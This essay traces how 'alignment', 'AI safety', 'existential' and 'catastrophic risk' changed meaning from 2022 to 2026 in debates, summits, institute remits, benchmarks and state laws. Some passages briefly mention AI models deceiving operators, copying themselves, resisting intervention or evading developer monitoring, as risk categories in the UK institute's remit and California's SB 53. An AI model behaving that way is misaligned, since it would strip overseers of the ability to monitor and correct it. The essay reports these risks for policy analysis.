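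Christiano objected partly to Yudkowsky's method. He thought a researcher should first describe the problem they want to work on and then argue that it is important. In his view, Yudkowsky had in effect defined alignment as whatever really matters, so people argued about what the word refers to when they actually disagreed about what will happen. Christiano blamed the confusion on "a community being bad at defining and using terms", not on anyone stealing or corrupting a clear term. He sympathised with the proposal to say "notkilleveryoneism", but had little sympathy for Yudkowsky's complaints about drift. He usually described the goal in a longer phrase, such as working out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill people, and kept short words like "alignment" for particular technical problems.

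The weak point in Christiano's case is that it relies almost entirely on definitions. The person he was answering conceded that "alignment" had never referred only to existential risk, but maintained that conversations about it on LessWrong had usually been about little else. Bostrom's definition of the control problem mentions only harm to a project's interests, but he gave it in a book about superintelligence, and no reader would have thought he meant gender bias. People spoke of "the" alignment problem because they agreed that one problem was far more important than the rest. The same person admitted that this was an impression without rigorous evidence.

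This seems the best answer to Christiano, and it is largely right. Words often imply more than their definitions state. When someone says they are "on the pill", everybody understands which pill, although no definition of "pill" mentions contraception. For several years "alignment" probably worked in a similar way among people who had read the same essays. TIME's description of the field includes both the aim of preventing Terminator-like scenarios and the means, which is making AI systems do what their creators want. When companies adopted the word, they kept only the means. This changed how the word was used, even if every early definition permits the new use.

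OpenAI's use of "alignment" was closer to Christiano's definition than Yudkowsky's use was, so the drift does not show that the companies did anything wrong. Christiano's opponent fell back on the narrower claim that some of what OpenAI called alignment was not alignment, because getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better made it more capable. Christiano replied that teaching a model to understand an instruction improves its capability, but training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. By that test, much of the work on InstructGPT was alignment, since GPT-3 could often do what it was asked but did something else.

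Christiano also pointed out that if the context is part of the meaning, and the control problem concerns only superintelligence, then nobody was working on it in 2023, because no superintelligence existed. Anyone who wanted to count only some current research would have to argue about which methods will still work on far more capable machines. Christiano thought people were free to use the word as they liked, but that this was a poor reason to be angry with AI companies.

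Some of his opponents wanted "alignment" to exclude more, while others defended the broad definition on historical grounds. In one exchange, Christiano insisted that Yudkowsky's definition came later than his own, then accepted that he had the date wrong. He still thought the broad definition didn't help people who complained that "alignment" had come to include too much. One defender of the broad definition, commenting on *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, had hoped that a broad meaning would remind AI companies that they owed the world more than obedient machines, but wrote that "it seems that I've lost that argument".

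### The extinction statement uses neither word

On 30 May 2023, a week before Andreessen's essay, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

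The statement used neither "safety" nor "alignment", though "safety" was in the name of the organisation. It named the outcome that the signatories feared, so they did not have to agree on what to call the work of preventing it. It also did not explain how AI might cause extinction or propose a policy, which made it easier for rivals to sign. The phrase "risk of extinction from AI" was hard to mistake for a complaint about rude chatbots, even for people who dismissed the risk, as Andreessen did the following week.

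## 2023 to 2024: AI safety comes to include present-day harms

### A wide definition and a narrow agenda at Bletchley

Five months after the extinction statement, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that "AI safety" had no "universally agreed definition" and suggested a very broad one, "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world. This definition covers both a chatbot that distresses a teenager and an AI that seizes power.

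The summit's agenda was much narrower than the definition. It would focus on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day, and on two risks from it. These were misuse, such as someone using a model to help with a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems, which the government wanted to be "aligned with our values and intentions". The government wrote that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and national policies could deal with them better. People who studied bias could still cite the broader definition, even though the agenda suited those who feared extinction.

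Some critics objected more to the word "frontier" than to "safety". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who had called "frontier model" "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation.

At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It included much of what the plan had set aside. They called human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important" and urgent. They also warned that frontier systems might amplify disinformation, although the plan had left misinformation to other forums.

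The countries set a wider agenda than the plan had, but they used the word "safety" more narrowly. They listed it alongside fairness, ethics and privacy, which would be redundant if safety already covered every harm. They also wrote of "particular safety risks" from frontier models, which might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not mention extinction or existential risk. The plan's narrow priorities still survived the meeting. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government reported that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

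The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains summaries by the chairs of the first day's discussions. The group on loss of control concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", though nobody could yet rule one out for future models. The group on AI in society, however, concluded that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", and recommended known solutions from the field of trust and safety.

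### Harris and the word "existential"

Vice President Kamala Harris made the second usage famous on the same day, in a speech at the American embassy in London. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bio-weapons", which people often call existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. She agreed that these were profound and demanded global action. She then turned to harms that were already happening and that, to many people, "also feel existential". She gave four examples:

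- an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs
- a young father who goes to prison because biased facial recognition misidentified him
- a public that cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-generated misinformation

In each case she asked whether the harm was not existential for the person, the family or democracy. She proposed defining AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

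The analogy works quite well. Existential risk includes permanently ruining humanity's future, and a wrongful conviction can similarly ruin a father's future. Ordinary English also allows this use, since people speak of an existential threat to a company or a newspaper. But if a harm is existential whenever it ruins someone's life, the word also fits many car crashes and burglaries, and a listener can no longer tell whether an "existential" danger threatens one family or everyone. Supporters of the term "AI existential safety" had relied on the adjective to prevent this confusion.

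Harris also narrowed the word, though less obviously. Both of her examples of threats to humanity involve people using AI as a weapon, and she did not mention an AI that escapes human control, the danger that had most worried the people who popularised the term. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI* repeated this narrower meaning, describing "existential" fears as fears of cyberattacks and bioweapons. This is arguably better evidence of message dilution than the four examples, because Harris argued openly for adding those, whereas loss of control dropped out without discussion.

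### What the first safety institutes planned to study

Both governments announced a national institute that week. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British one the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its early tests would probably cover four areas:

1. Dual-use capabilities, such as helping criminals with cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, weapons or large disinformation campaigns.
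2. Societal impacts, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased answers, discrimination and damage to democracy.
3. System safety and security, meaning how easily someone could break a model's safeguards or exploit poorly protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
4. Loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself, resist attempts to intervene or help to build more powerful AI.

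The summit had largely left societal impacts to others, but the institute now included them in its programme alongside loss of control. In her foreword, the responsible minister, Michelle Donelan, quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's advice that it is sometimes worthwhile "to take science fiction seriously". But she also hoped to move the discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical". The institute would not declare any system "safe", because tests might miss some of what a model can do.

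The American institute's remit focused more on present-day harms. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute was to develop ways of evaluating "dangerous capabilities" and write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, preventing algorithmic discrimination, ensuring transparency and protecting privacy. The announcement did not mention an AI's ability to escape control, though "dangerous capabilities" could include it. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes the institute's strategy, released six months later, as covering risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights".

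The White House did not use "safety" consistently. The same announcement describes draft rules for government uses of AI that affect "the rights and safety of the public", which separates freedom from discrimination from safety. A remit is also weak evidence of what an institute's staff will spend their time on, but it does show what officials were willing to call safety, which for a short time was nearly everything. Both governments later removed "safety" from the institutes' names.

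### Turning "safety" into a list of hazards

A benchmark has to define safety more exactly than a speech does, because someone has to mark the answers. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics known for measuring the speed of AI hardware and software, formed a working group on AI safety in late 2023. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) listed 13 categories of hazard. The trial version used 43,090 prompts to test seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The other six were specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content.

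To qualify, a hazard had to involve something that countries widely recognise as illegal, or pose an especially high risk to society or individuals. The group interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 earlier lists, along with at least ten sets of community guidelines from trust and safety teams. The use of these guidelines helps explain why much of the resulting list resembles a social network's rules.

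Vidgen and colleagues mention "rogue AI agents" in their introduction as one of the dangers of unsafe AI, but the benchmark's 13 categories do not include loss of control, a central concern of the existential-risk community. This is probably partly because of the test's format. The benchmark sends a chatbot a prompt and checks its answer. This can show whether the chatbot will provide a recipe for nerve gas, but not what an AI would do with access to a company's bank account and a week without supervision. The categories also omit discriminatory decisions, a central concern of AI ethics. These are also hard to detect in a single answer, since one rejected job applicant is very little evidence of discrimination.

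For the first full version, MLCommons changed the name to the "AI Risk and Reliability Benchmark". *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 categories. It now places elections under specialised advice and lists bias only as a possible addition. Some of the rules show that a workable definition of safety can be far from preventing harm. People who mark medical, legal, financial or electoral answers check whether the chatbot gave advice and whether it added a disclaimer, but ignore whether the advice seems true. Under the rules, a chatbot may demean people for their profession or politics but not for sensitive personal characteristics. Companies can leave out the tests for sexual content, because such content may be a feature of one product and unacceptable in another meant for children.

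The table compares what each of these sources counted as "safety".

| Source | Present-day harms | Extreme harms |
|---|---|---|
| UK government's plan for the summit | All, by its definition; it left bias, misinformation and automation off the agenda | Misuse in biological attacks or cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Bletchley Declaration | Disinformation; it called bias and privacy urgent but listed them beside safety | Misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; loss of control |
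| Harris's speech | Faulty healthcare decisions, deepfake abuse, biased facial recognition, misinformation | Cyberattacks and bioweapons |
| UK government's remit for its institute | Psychological harm, privacy loss, manipulation, bias, discrimination, damage to democracy | Weapons, cybercrime, loss of control |
| White House's remit for its institute | Discrimination, privacy loss, lack of transparency, unlabelled AI content | "Dangerous capabilities" |
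| Vidgen and colleagues' list | Crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, privacy loss, defamation, poor advice, sexual content, copying protected works, election harms | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and powerful explosives |

Most rows include weapons of mass destruction or the attacks they make possible. Loss of control appears by name only in the three texts that the British government wrote or published.

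### The case for the wide meaning

British officials had adopted the wide definition without arguing for it, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued for it in 2025. Under what they call the "Safety Conception", AI safety includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. They contrast this with the "Catastrophic Conception", under which the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems. Some descriptions of the field start with the first conception and then move to the second. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that it was "particularly concerned with existential risks".

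Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "conceptual engineering", in which philosophers ask which concept it would be best to have. This makes the term's history much less important, because its first users may have defined it badly. The two philosophers want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and helps to reduce the harm that AI causes. They expect a definition to reduce harm indirectly, by influencing which research people fund and which experts they consult.

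They point out that AI safety includes both philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and technical work on spotting unusual inputs to a model. An interest in preventing harm connects the two better than an interest in catastrophe does, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. They also see continuities between the harms themselves. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because the text it learned from contained both. An AI-assisted tyranny could be a larger version of the damage to elections that other researchers already study.

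On the second job, they compare two imaginary research communities. One funds whatever it expects to reduce harm the most, and the other considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. They expect the first to do better because it rules out no promising project or useful expert in advance.

They describe two ways in which the narrower community could go wrong. The first is that it could exclude people whatever the quality of their work. Suppose two teams run similar experiments on an existing chatbot. Under the Catastrophic Conception, a team's work counts as AI safety only if the team also argues that its results will carry over to much more powerful systems, and the teams that make this argument will mostly be those already worried about catastrophe. The second is "safety-washing". If safety is only about future catastrophes, a company can talk about it at length while resisting rules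 that would make its current products less harmful.

The Safety Conception is broad, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on whether a company's power over the public is legitimate, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on new benefits that AI might bring. Their practical proposals are moderate. They recommend that researchers who study toxic chatbots follow work on the inner workings of models, that the two groups publish in the same places, and that companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

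### Would the largest harm get lost?

The main objection to using "AI safety" for every harm from AI is that the term no longer singles out the largest harms. A minister who hears that the government spends £100 million on "AI safety" may feel reassured about extinction even if most of the money goes to work on deepfakes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a version of this worry about research, that work on catastrophic harms would get less priority. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, because a community that judges projects on their merits would still fund it if it reduced harm more than the alternatives. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case giving it priority makes people less safe.

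This reply assumes a community that always funds the most useful work, which is most of what is in dispute. Such a community will do well whatever it calls itself, but the objection is about funders who judge less carefully and may take the label as a guide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that work on existing systems is much easier to do and assess. A funder who likes measurable results will therefore drift towards work on present-day harms without deciding that extinction matters less. Something like this may have happened at MLCommons, where rogue AI appeared in the introduction but the tests covered what a single chatbot answer can reveal.

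Other broad fields have separate names for their subfields. "Medicine" covers both hay fever and cancer, but people don't conclude from this that cancer is trivial, partly because oncology has its own name, departments and budgets. "AI existential safety" could similarly distinguish work on existential risks within AI safety. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this solution too, writing that their arguments apply to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risks, "regardless of what label it gives this discipline".

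This is the least convincing part of their case. Oncologists have their own specialism even though they share journals, methods and patients with other doctors. The argument that AI safety should include work on bias is strong, but it gives little reason to deprive people who work on extinction risk of a name for their work.

### What safety engineers mean by "safety"

Other critics think the existential-risk community has little right to complain about losing the word "safety", because engineers used it first. Fearnley and Habli's definition of a safe system comes from this older engineering tradition. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it, engineers usually identify the situations in which a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the overall risk. They study the machine together with the people and organisations around it.

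Ghosh and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to suggest doses of a drug. A wrong suggestion is a hazard, and a poisoned patient is the harm. The risk depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes, how toxic the drug is and whether a pharmacist checks the dose. An engineer could make the hospital safer by adding a second check, without changing the chatbot. The same chatbot would be more dangerous if a patient used it at home.

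Safety in this sense depends on the setting, so it makes little sense to call a model safe without saying where people will use it. Vidgen and colleagues say they do not test the safety of models "in general", and note that an assistant in a doctor's office needs different standards from one that helps novelists. But the successor benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues covers only part of what an engineer would do. They state that their list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". The benchmark can show that a chatbot gave a forbidden answer, but not how likely the answer was to hurt anyone.

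The existential-risk community's usage also differs from the engineers' in that it often concerns the goals of a machine nobody has built, so there are no accident records, failure rates or known surroundings to study. Some of the remedies are still familiar to engineers. At Bletchley, the group on the role of scientists concluded that "we have a lot to learn from safety engineering" and asked for off switches that nobody can remove, much like the emergency stop button on a factory machine.

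Some evidence suggests that the community borrowed the word "safety" from engineers. Yampolskiy's 2011 publication had "safety engineering" in its title. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite several works that connect AI safety with safety engineering, including a 2013 paper that Yampolskiy co-wrote and a 2022 paper by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues. People with quite different concerns have thus traced AI safety to the same field. The community seems to have borrowed the word openly, and engineers still use it.

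A better complaint is that the AI safety community took the authority of safety engineering, an established discipline, without most of its methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept the facts behind this complaint but reject the idea that AI safety is by definition a branch of safety engineering. That definition would exclude Bostrom's theoretical work, estimates of the chance of an AI takeover and proposals to license powerful models. An engineer could reply that all this work may be worthwhile but needs a different name.

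### "Safety" and the neglect of AI ethics

The charge that safety pushed AI ethics aside is more about attention than about vocabulary. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, calls AI safety "necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic" and argues that governments and corporations promoted it with little help from academics. By then, researchers had spent years studying the social effects of AI and had founded at least four conferences on the subject between 2018 and 2021. Deepak P. lists the words they used, including ethics, equity, responsibility, trust and accountability. "Safety" is not on the list, so AI ethics did not lose its name to the existential-risk community, though on this account it did lose its place in discussions with governments.

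Deepak P.'s main example is a job applicant whom an AI rejects for reasons that correlate with gender or race. The software may be free of bugs and secure against hackers, and the applicant may never learn why she was rejected. Deepak P. calls this a "harm of misalignment", which shows how much the word's meaning had broadened by 2024. To detect such harm, people may need to see the system's code and training data, the objective its makers gave it, or the reasons for each decision. If "safe" means only that nothing visibly goes wrong, a company can meet the definition by keeping all of these secret, which would give discriminatory or exploitative AI a "veneer of safety".

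Deepak P. also sees a change in European law. The first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, mostly used "safety" to refer to people's health and safety, and called a part of a product a "safety component" if its failure would endanger people or property. In December 2023 a European Parliament press release announced a deal to ensure that "AI in Europe is safe". Deepak P. reads this as a shift from keeping people safe to keeping the AI safe. The press release is thin evidence for that, especially since the same sentence also promises to respect fundamental rights. Calling a product safe also usually means that it is safe for the people who use it.

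The documents of November 2023 partly support the broader complaint. The British plan for Bletchley referred bias and discrimination to other forums, as one would expect if "safety" was crowding them out. But both institutes' remits included discrimination, and the American one included transparency, so Deepak P. goes too far in finding hardly any practical interest in these subjects. Harris also announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to causes that included workers' rights, transparency and preventing discrimination.

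People who share the complaint disagree about the remedy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to include the ethicists, and they cite a 2023 article in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson as one of several earlier proposals for a broader field. Deepak P. is more suspicious of the label. Both sides worry that companies will hide behind the word "safety", but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a wider definition would make this harder. A wider definition would help only if someone tested for the newly included harms. A chatbot could rank women's job applications below men's and still earn the top grade, "Excellent", on MLCommons's benchmark, which had no test for that.

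## 2025 to 2026: AI safety in politics and law

In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute with "AI safety" in its name. By June 2025 both had removed "safety" from the names. The term was acquiring negative connotations in parts of American politics. Meanwhile, state legislators were writing laws about many of the dangers it had come to cover. California's legislators addressed harm to lonely teenagers and harm from an AI that escapes control in separate statutes, with separate definitions.

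### Vance's speech in Paris

The summits that began at Bletchley had changed their name by February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the new American vice president, told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which he described as the title of a conference a couple of years earlier. He added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

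According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance had several objections besides political bias. He thought excessive regulation could kill an industry that was just taking off. He also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to hold back smaller competitors, and advised politicians to ask whom each rule would benefit. He then complained that governments, businesses and nonprofits had used AI to promote "downright ahistorical social agendas". His examples were image generators that showed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women.

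Those pictures came from the sort of product decision that Christiano had tried to separate from alignment in 2022. Researchers who feared extinction had no particular reason to want an AI to draw George Washington as black. None of Vance's examples concerned an AI that resists its operators, but he moved from safety regulations to absurd pictures in under a minute, and a listener could easily have concluded that the same people were behind both.

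Vance accepted some uses of the word "safety". He wanted the internet to be "a safe place" and supported protecting a child from a predator, but he distinguished this from keeping an adult away from an opinion that a government considers misinformation. An approving opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), quotes him conceding that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

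In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, welcomed the speech. It repeated a magazine's description of the Bletchley summit as a "doom-obsessed mess" and criticised President Biden's administration for warning that algorithms could be unsafe or biased. These were rather different worries, since Bletchley's organisers had tried to leave bias to other forums. R Street treated them as one pessimistic mood, which is coherent because someone who thinks governments should generally let companies experiment has little need to distinguish between the reasons for stopping them.

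### The institutes change their names

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. According to the release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

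Officials presented this as hardly a change. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Parallel Parliament (2025) records Kyle telling MPs ten days later that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which included bias and discrimination. The Independent noted that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had promised it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Both accounts can be true only if the staff had never done much about bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

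The original concern about loss of control survived the renaming, but the press release did not make this clear. All the dangers it named come from people misusing AI, and "security" usually implies an attacker, so a machine with the wrong goals does not obviously belong on the list. Kyle (2025) addressed the subject in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He explained that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, and near the end he warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them.

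The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The centre would be the AI industry's main contact in government and would test models under voluntary agreements, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also check foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

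The new list omitted discrimination, privacy, transparency and the labelling of AI-generated content, which were all part of the institute's 2023 remit. The American list had never named loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" made it harder to add, because researchers can demonstrate that a model deceives people in a test but not that a machine that does not exist yet will take over. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, still welcomed the announcement, describing the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in its statement *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by MacKenzie.

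The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, also changed the vocabulary of its outside partners. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that in March 2025 NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. These were the favourite terms of two communities that had quarrelled for years. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of the consortium these scientists belonged to. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may mention their membership in public only by using an approved statement, which refers to the "innovative and secure development and use of AI".

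The consortium's work seems to have changed less than the words used to describe it. NIST expects much of the earlier research to continue and is restarting the group on chemical and biological security. Another group will study "bias effects", misinformation and leaks of sensitive information in language models, this time to help intelligence analysts.

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025 that dealt with bias from the opposite direction. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two principles: models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be politically neutral, without favouring "ideological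 dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) gives accuracy as its reason. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order covers only what the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate private products. A company can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing the instructions and specifications it gives its model. If it breaches its contract and doesn't fix the problem, it may have to pay for removing the model.

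An engineer would recognise the order as an alignment specification, although it uses neither "safety" nor "alignment". In it, a customer describes how a model should behave and expects the developer to train it accordingly. The order also answers, for federal purchases, Andreessen's earlier question about whose values an aligned AI would follow.

Politicians from both parties have also used the word "existential" for something other than the end of humanity. Harris applied it in 2023 to disasters that ruin one person's life, and Trump's order calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI".

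### Was safety confused with "wokeness"?

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), Krueger thinks that people have conflated AI safety with "wokeness", and that the Trump administration and technology interests have "weaponized" the confusion, which lets them dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. He admits that this was easier because chatbot developers' first safety efforts did focus on racial and gender bias. He adds that later studies found models biased against conservatives, so bias should worry both parties.

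Krueger also imagines future historians trying to follow the quarrel. As Krueger describes it, the safety community would like to be friends with both AI ethics researchers and accelerationists (who want AI to develop as fast as possible), but each group believes the safety community is the same as the other group.

Vance's speech did conflate the two subjects, and NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" in the same instruction. It is harder to show that anyone conflated them deliberately to dismiss the fear of extinction. The administration gave other reasons for its policy, including economic growth, competition with China and suspicion of large companies. These would have led it to resist a good deal of safety regulation even if no image generator had drawn George Washington as black. Britain's Labour government, which was not campaigning against wokeness, dropped the word "safety"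 four months before the Americans did. Krueger himself is unsure how well the tactic has worked and thinks confusion over the term has not damaged the debate too badly.

In 2023, some people in the existential-risk community complained that concern about bias was hijacking "AI safety". The two governments have since largely separated the subjects, as those people wanted, but under the names "security" and "standards". These names suggest hacking and technical committees more readily than losing control of an AI.

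### Safer users and safe models in state law

In the autumn of 2025, California enacted two laws that address different kinds of AI safety. The official summary of Senate Bill 243, quoted in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243*, refers to making a chatbot platform "safer for users". The summary of Senate Bill 53 on CalMatters refers to "ensuring the safety of a foundation model", a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. People who have worked in trust and safety would recognise the first phrase, and the researchers who popularised "AI safety" in the 2010s would recognise the second.

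In December 2025, New York's governor signed a third law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature amended it in early 2026 to resemble California's SB 53. The table compares the three laws.

| Law | Systems it covers | Harms it is about | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Suicide and self-harm, sexual material shown to minors, users who mistake the chatbot for a person | One user is enough |
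| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks by unsupervised AI, escape from control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same general categories | The same |

California's SB 243 defines the chatbots it covers by their relationship with the user. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* quotes the definition of a companion chatbot, which must give human-like responses and be capable of "meeting a user's social needs" over repeated conversations. Bots used only for customer service or technical help are exempt. The bill's text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise,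 and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, such as referring the user to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, according to Sidley.

SB 53 defines its subject mainly by how bad the outcome could be. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale in the table, in a single incident, by doing one of three things:

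- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committing a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

California law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Any developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that injures one person. They also include a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside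 a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. MIRI had warned in 2014 that a capable machine might deceive its operators.

The two California laws hardly overlap. If a companion chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, SB 243 would apply, but the deaths would probably not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because they would not come from a single incident and encouraging suicide is not plainly one of the three listed acts. A hiring tool that ranks women lower falls outside both laws. SB 53's "single incident" rule also excludes the gradual harm that Critch and Krueger had warned could come from competition between obedient AI systems.

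Lawyers have started to use "AI safety law" in a narrower sense, for laws about catastrophic risks. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. This usage is close to how the existential-risk community used "AI safety" before governments widened the term, though the disasters it covers are much smaller. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models.

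### Has "catastrophic risk" come to mean dozens of deaths?

In 2023, a forum commenter predicted that people would stretch "catastrophic risk" from millions of deaths to dozens. The numbers proved correct within about two years, when a California law set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An incident can therefore qualify without any deaths. When Soares explained in 2022 what he meant by a safe AGI, he was talking about more than a billion deaths.

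The thresholds also fell as the bills progressed. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis gives the figure in SB 53 as more than 100 people, and by September 2025 another Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. New York made almost the same reduction and also changed the term. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act used "critical harm" for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The amended act uses the graver term "catastrophic risk" instead, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the new figure of "more than fifty people".

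The threshold is a minimum that also covers extinction, so it would be unfair to call this simple dilution. A law that applied only to extinction could never be enforced, because nobody would be left to enforce it. People who fear extinction have good reason to want a low threshold, since an incident that injures 60 people might be the only warning anyone gets. The legislators also used "catastrophic" much as newspapers do when an airliner crashes, which is a more common sense of the word than the forum's.

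The definition is also strict in that it covers only a few kinds of AI behaviour. It excludes misinformation and offensive jokes, whatever their scale. Psychologists would say that "catastrophic risk" has crept vertically, to smaller disasters, but hardly at all horizontally, to other kinds of harm.

A developer can assess its model for "catastrophic risk" mostly by testing whether it would help somebody release a nerve agent on a train, and then report that the risk is low. A reader who knows the term from discussions of extinction may be more reassured than the tests justify.

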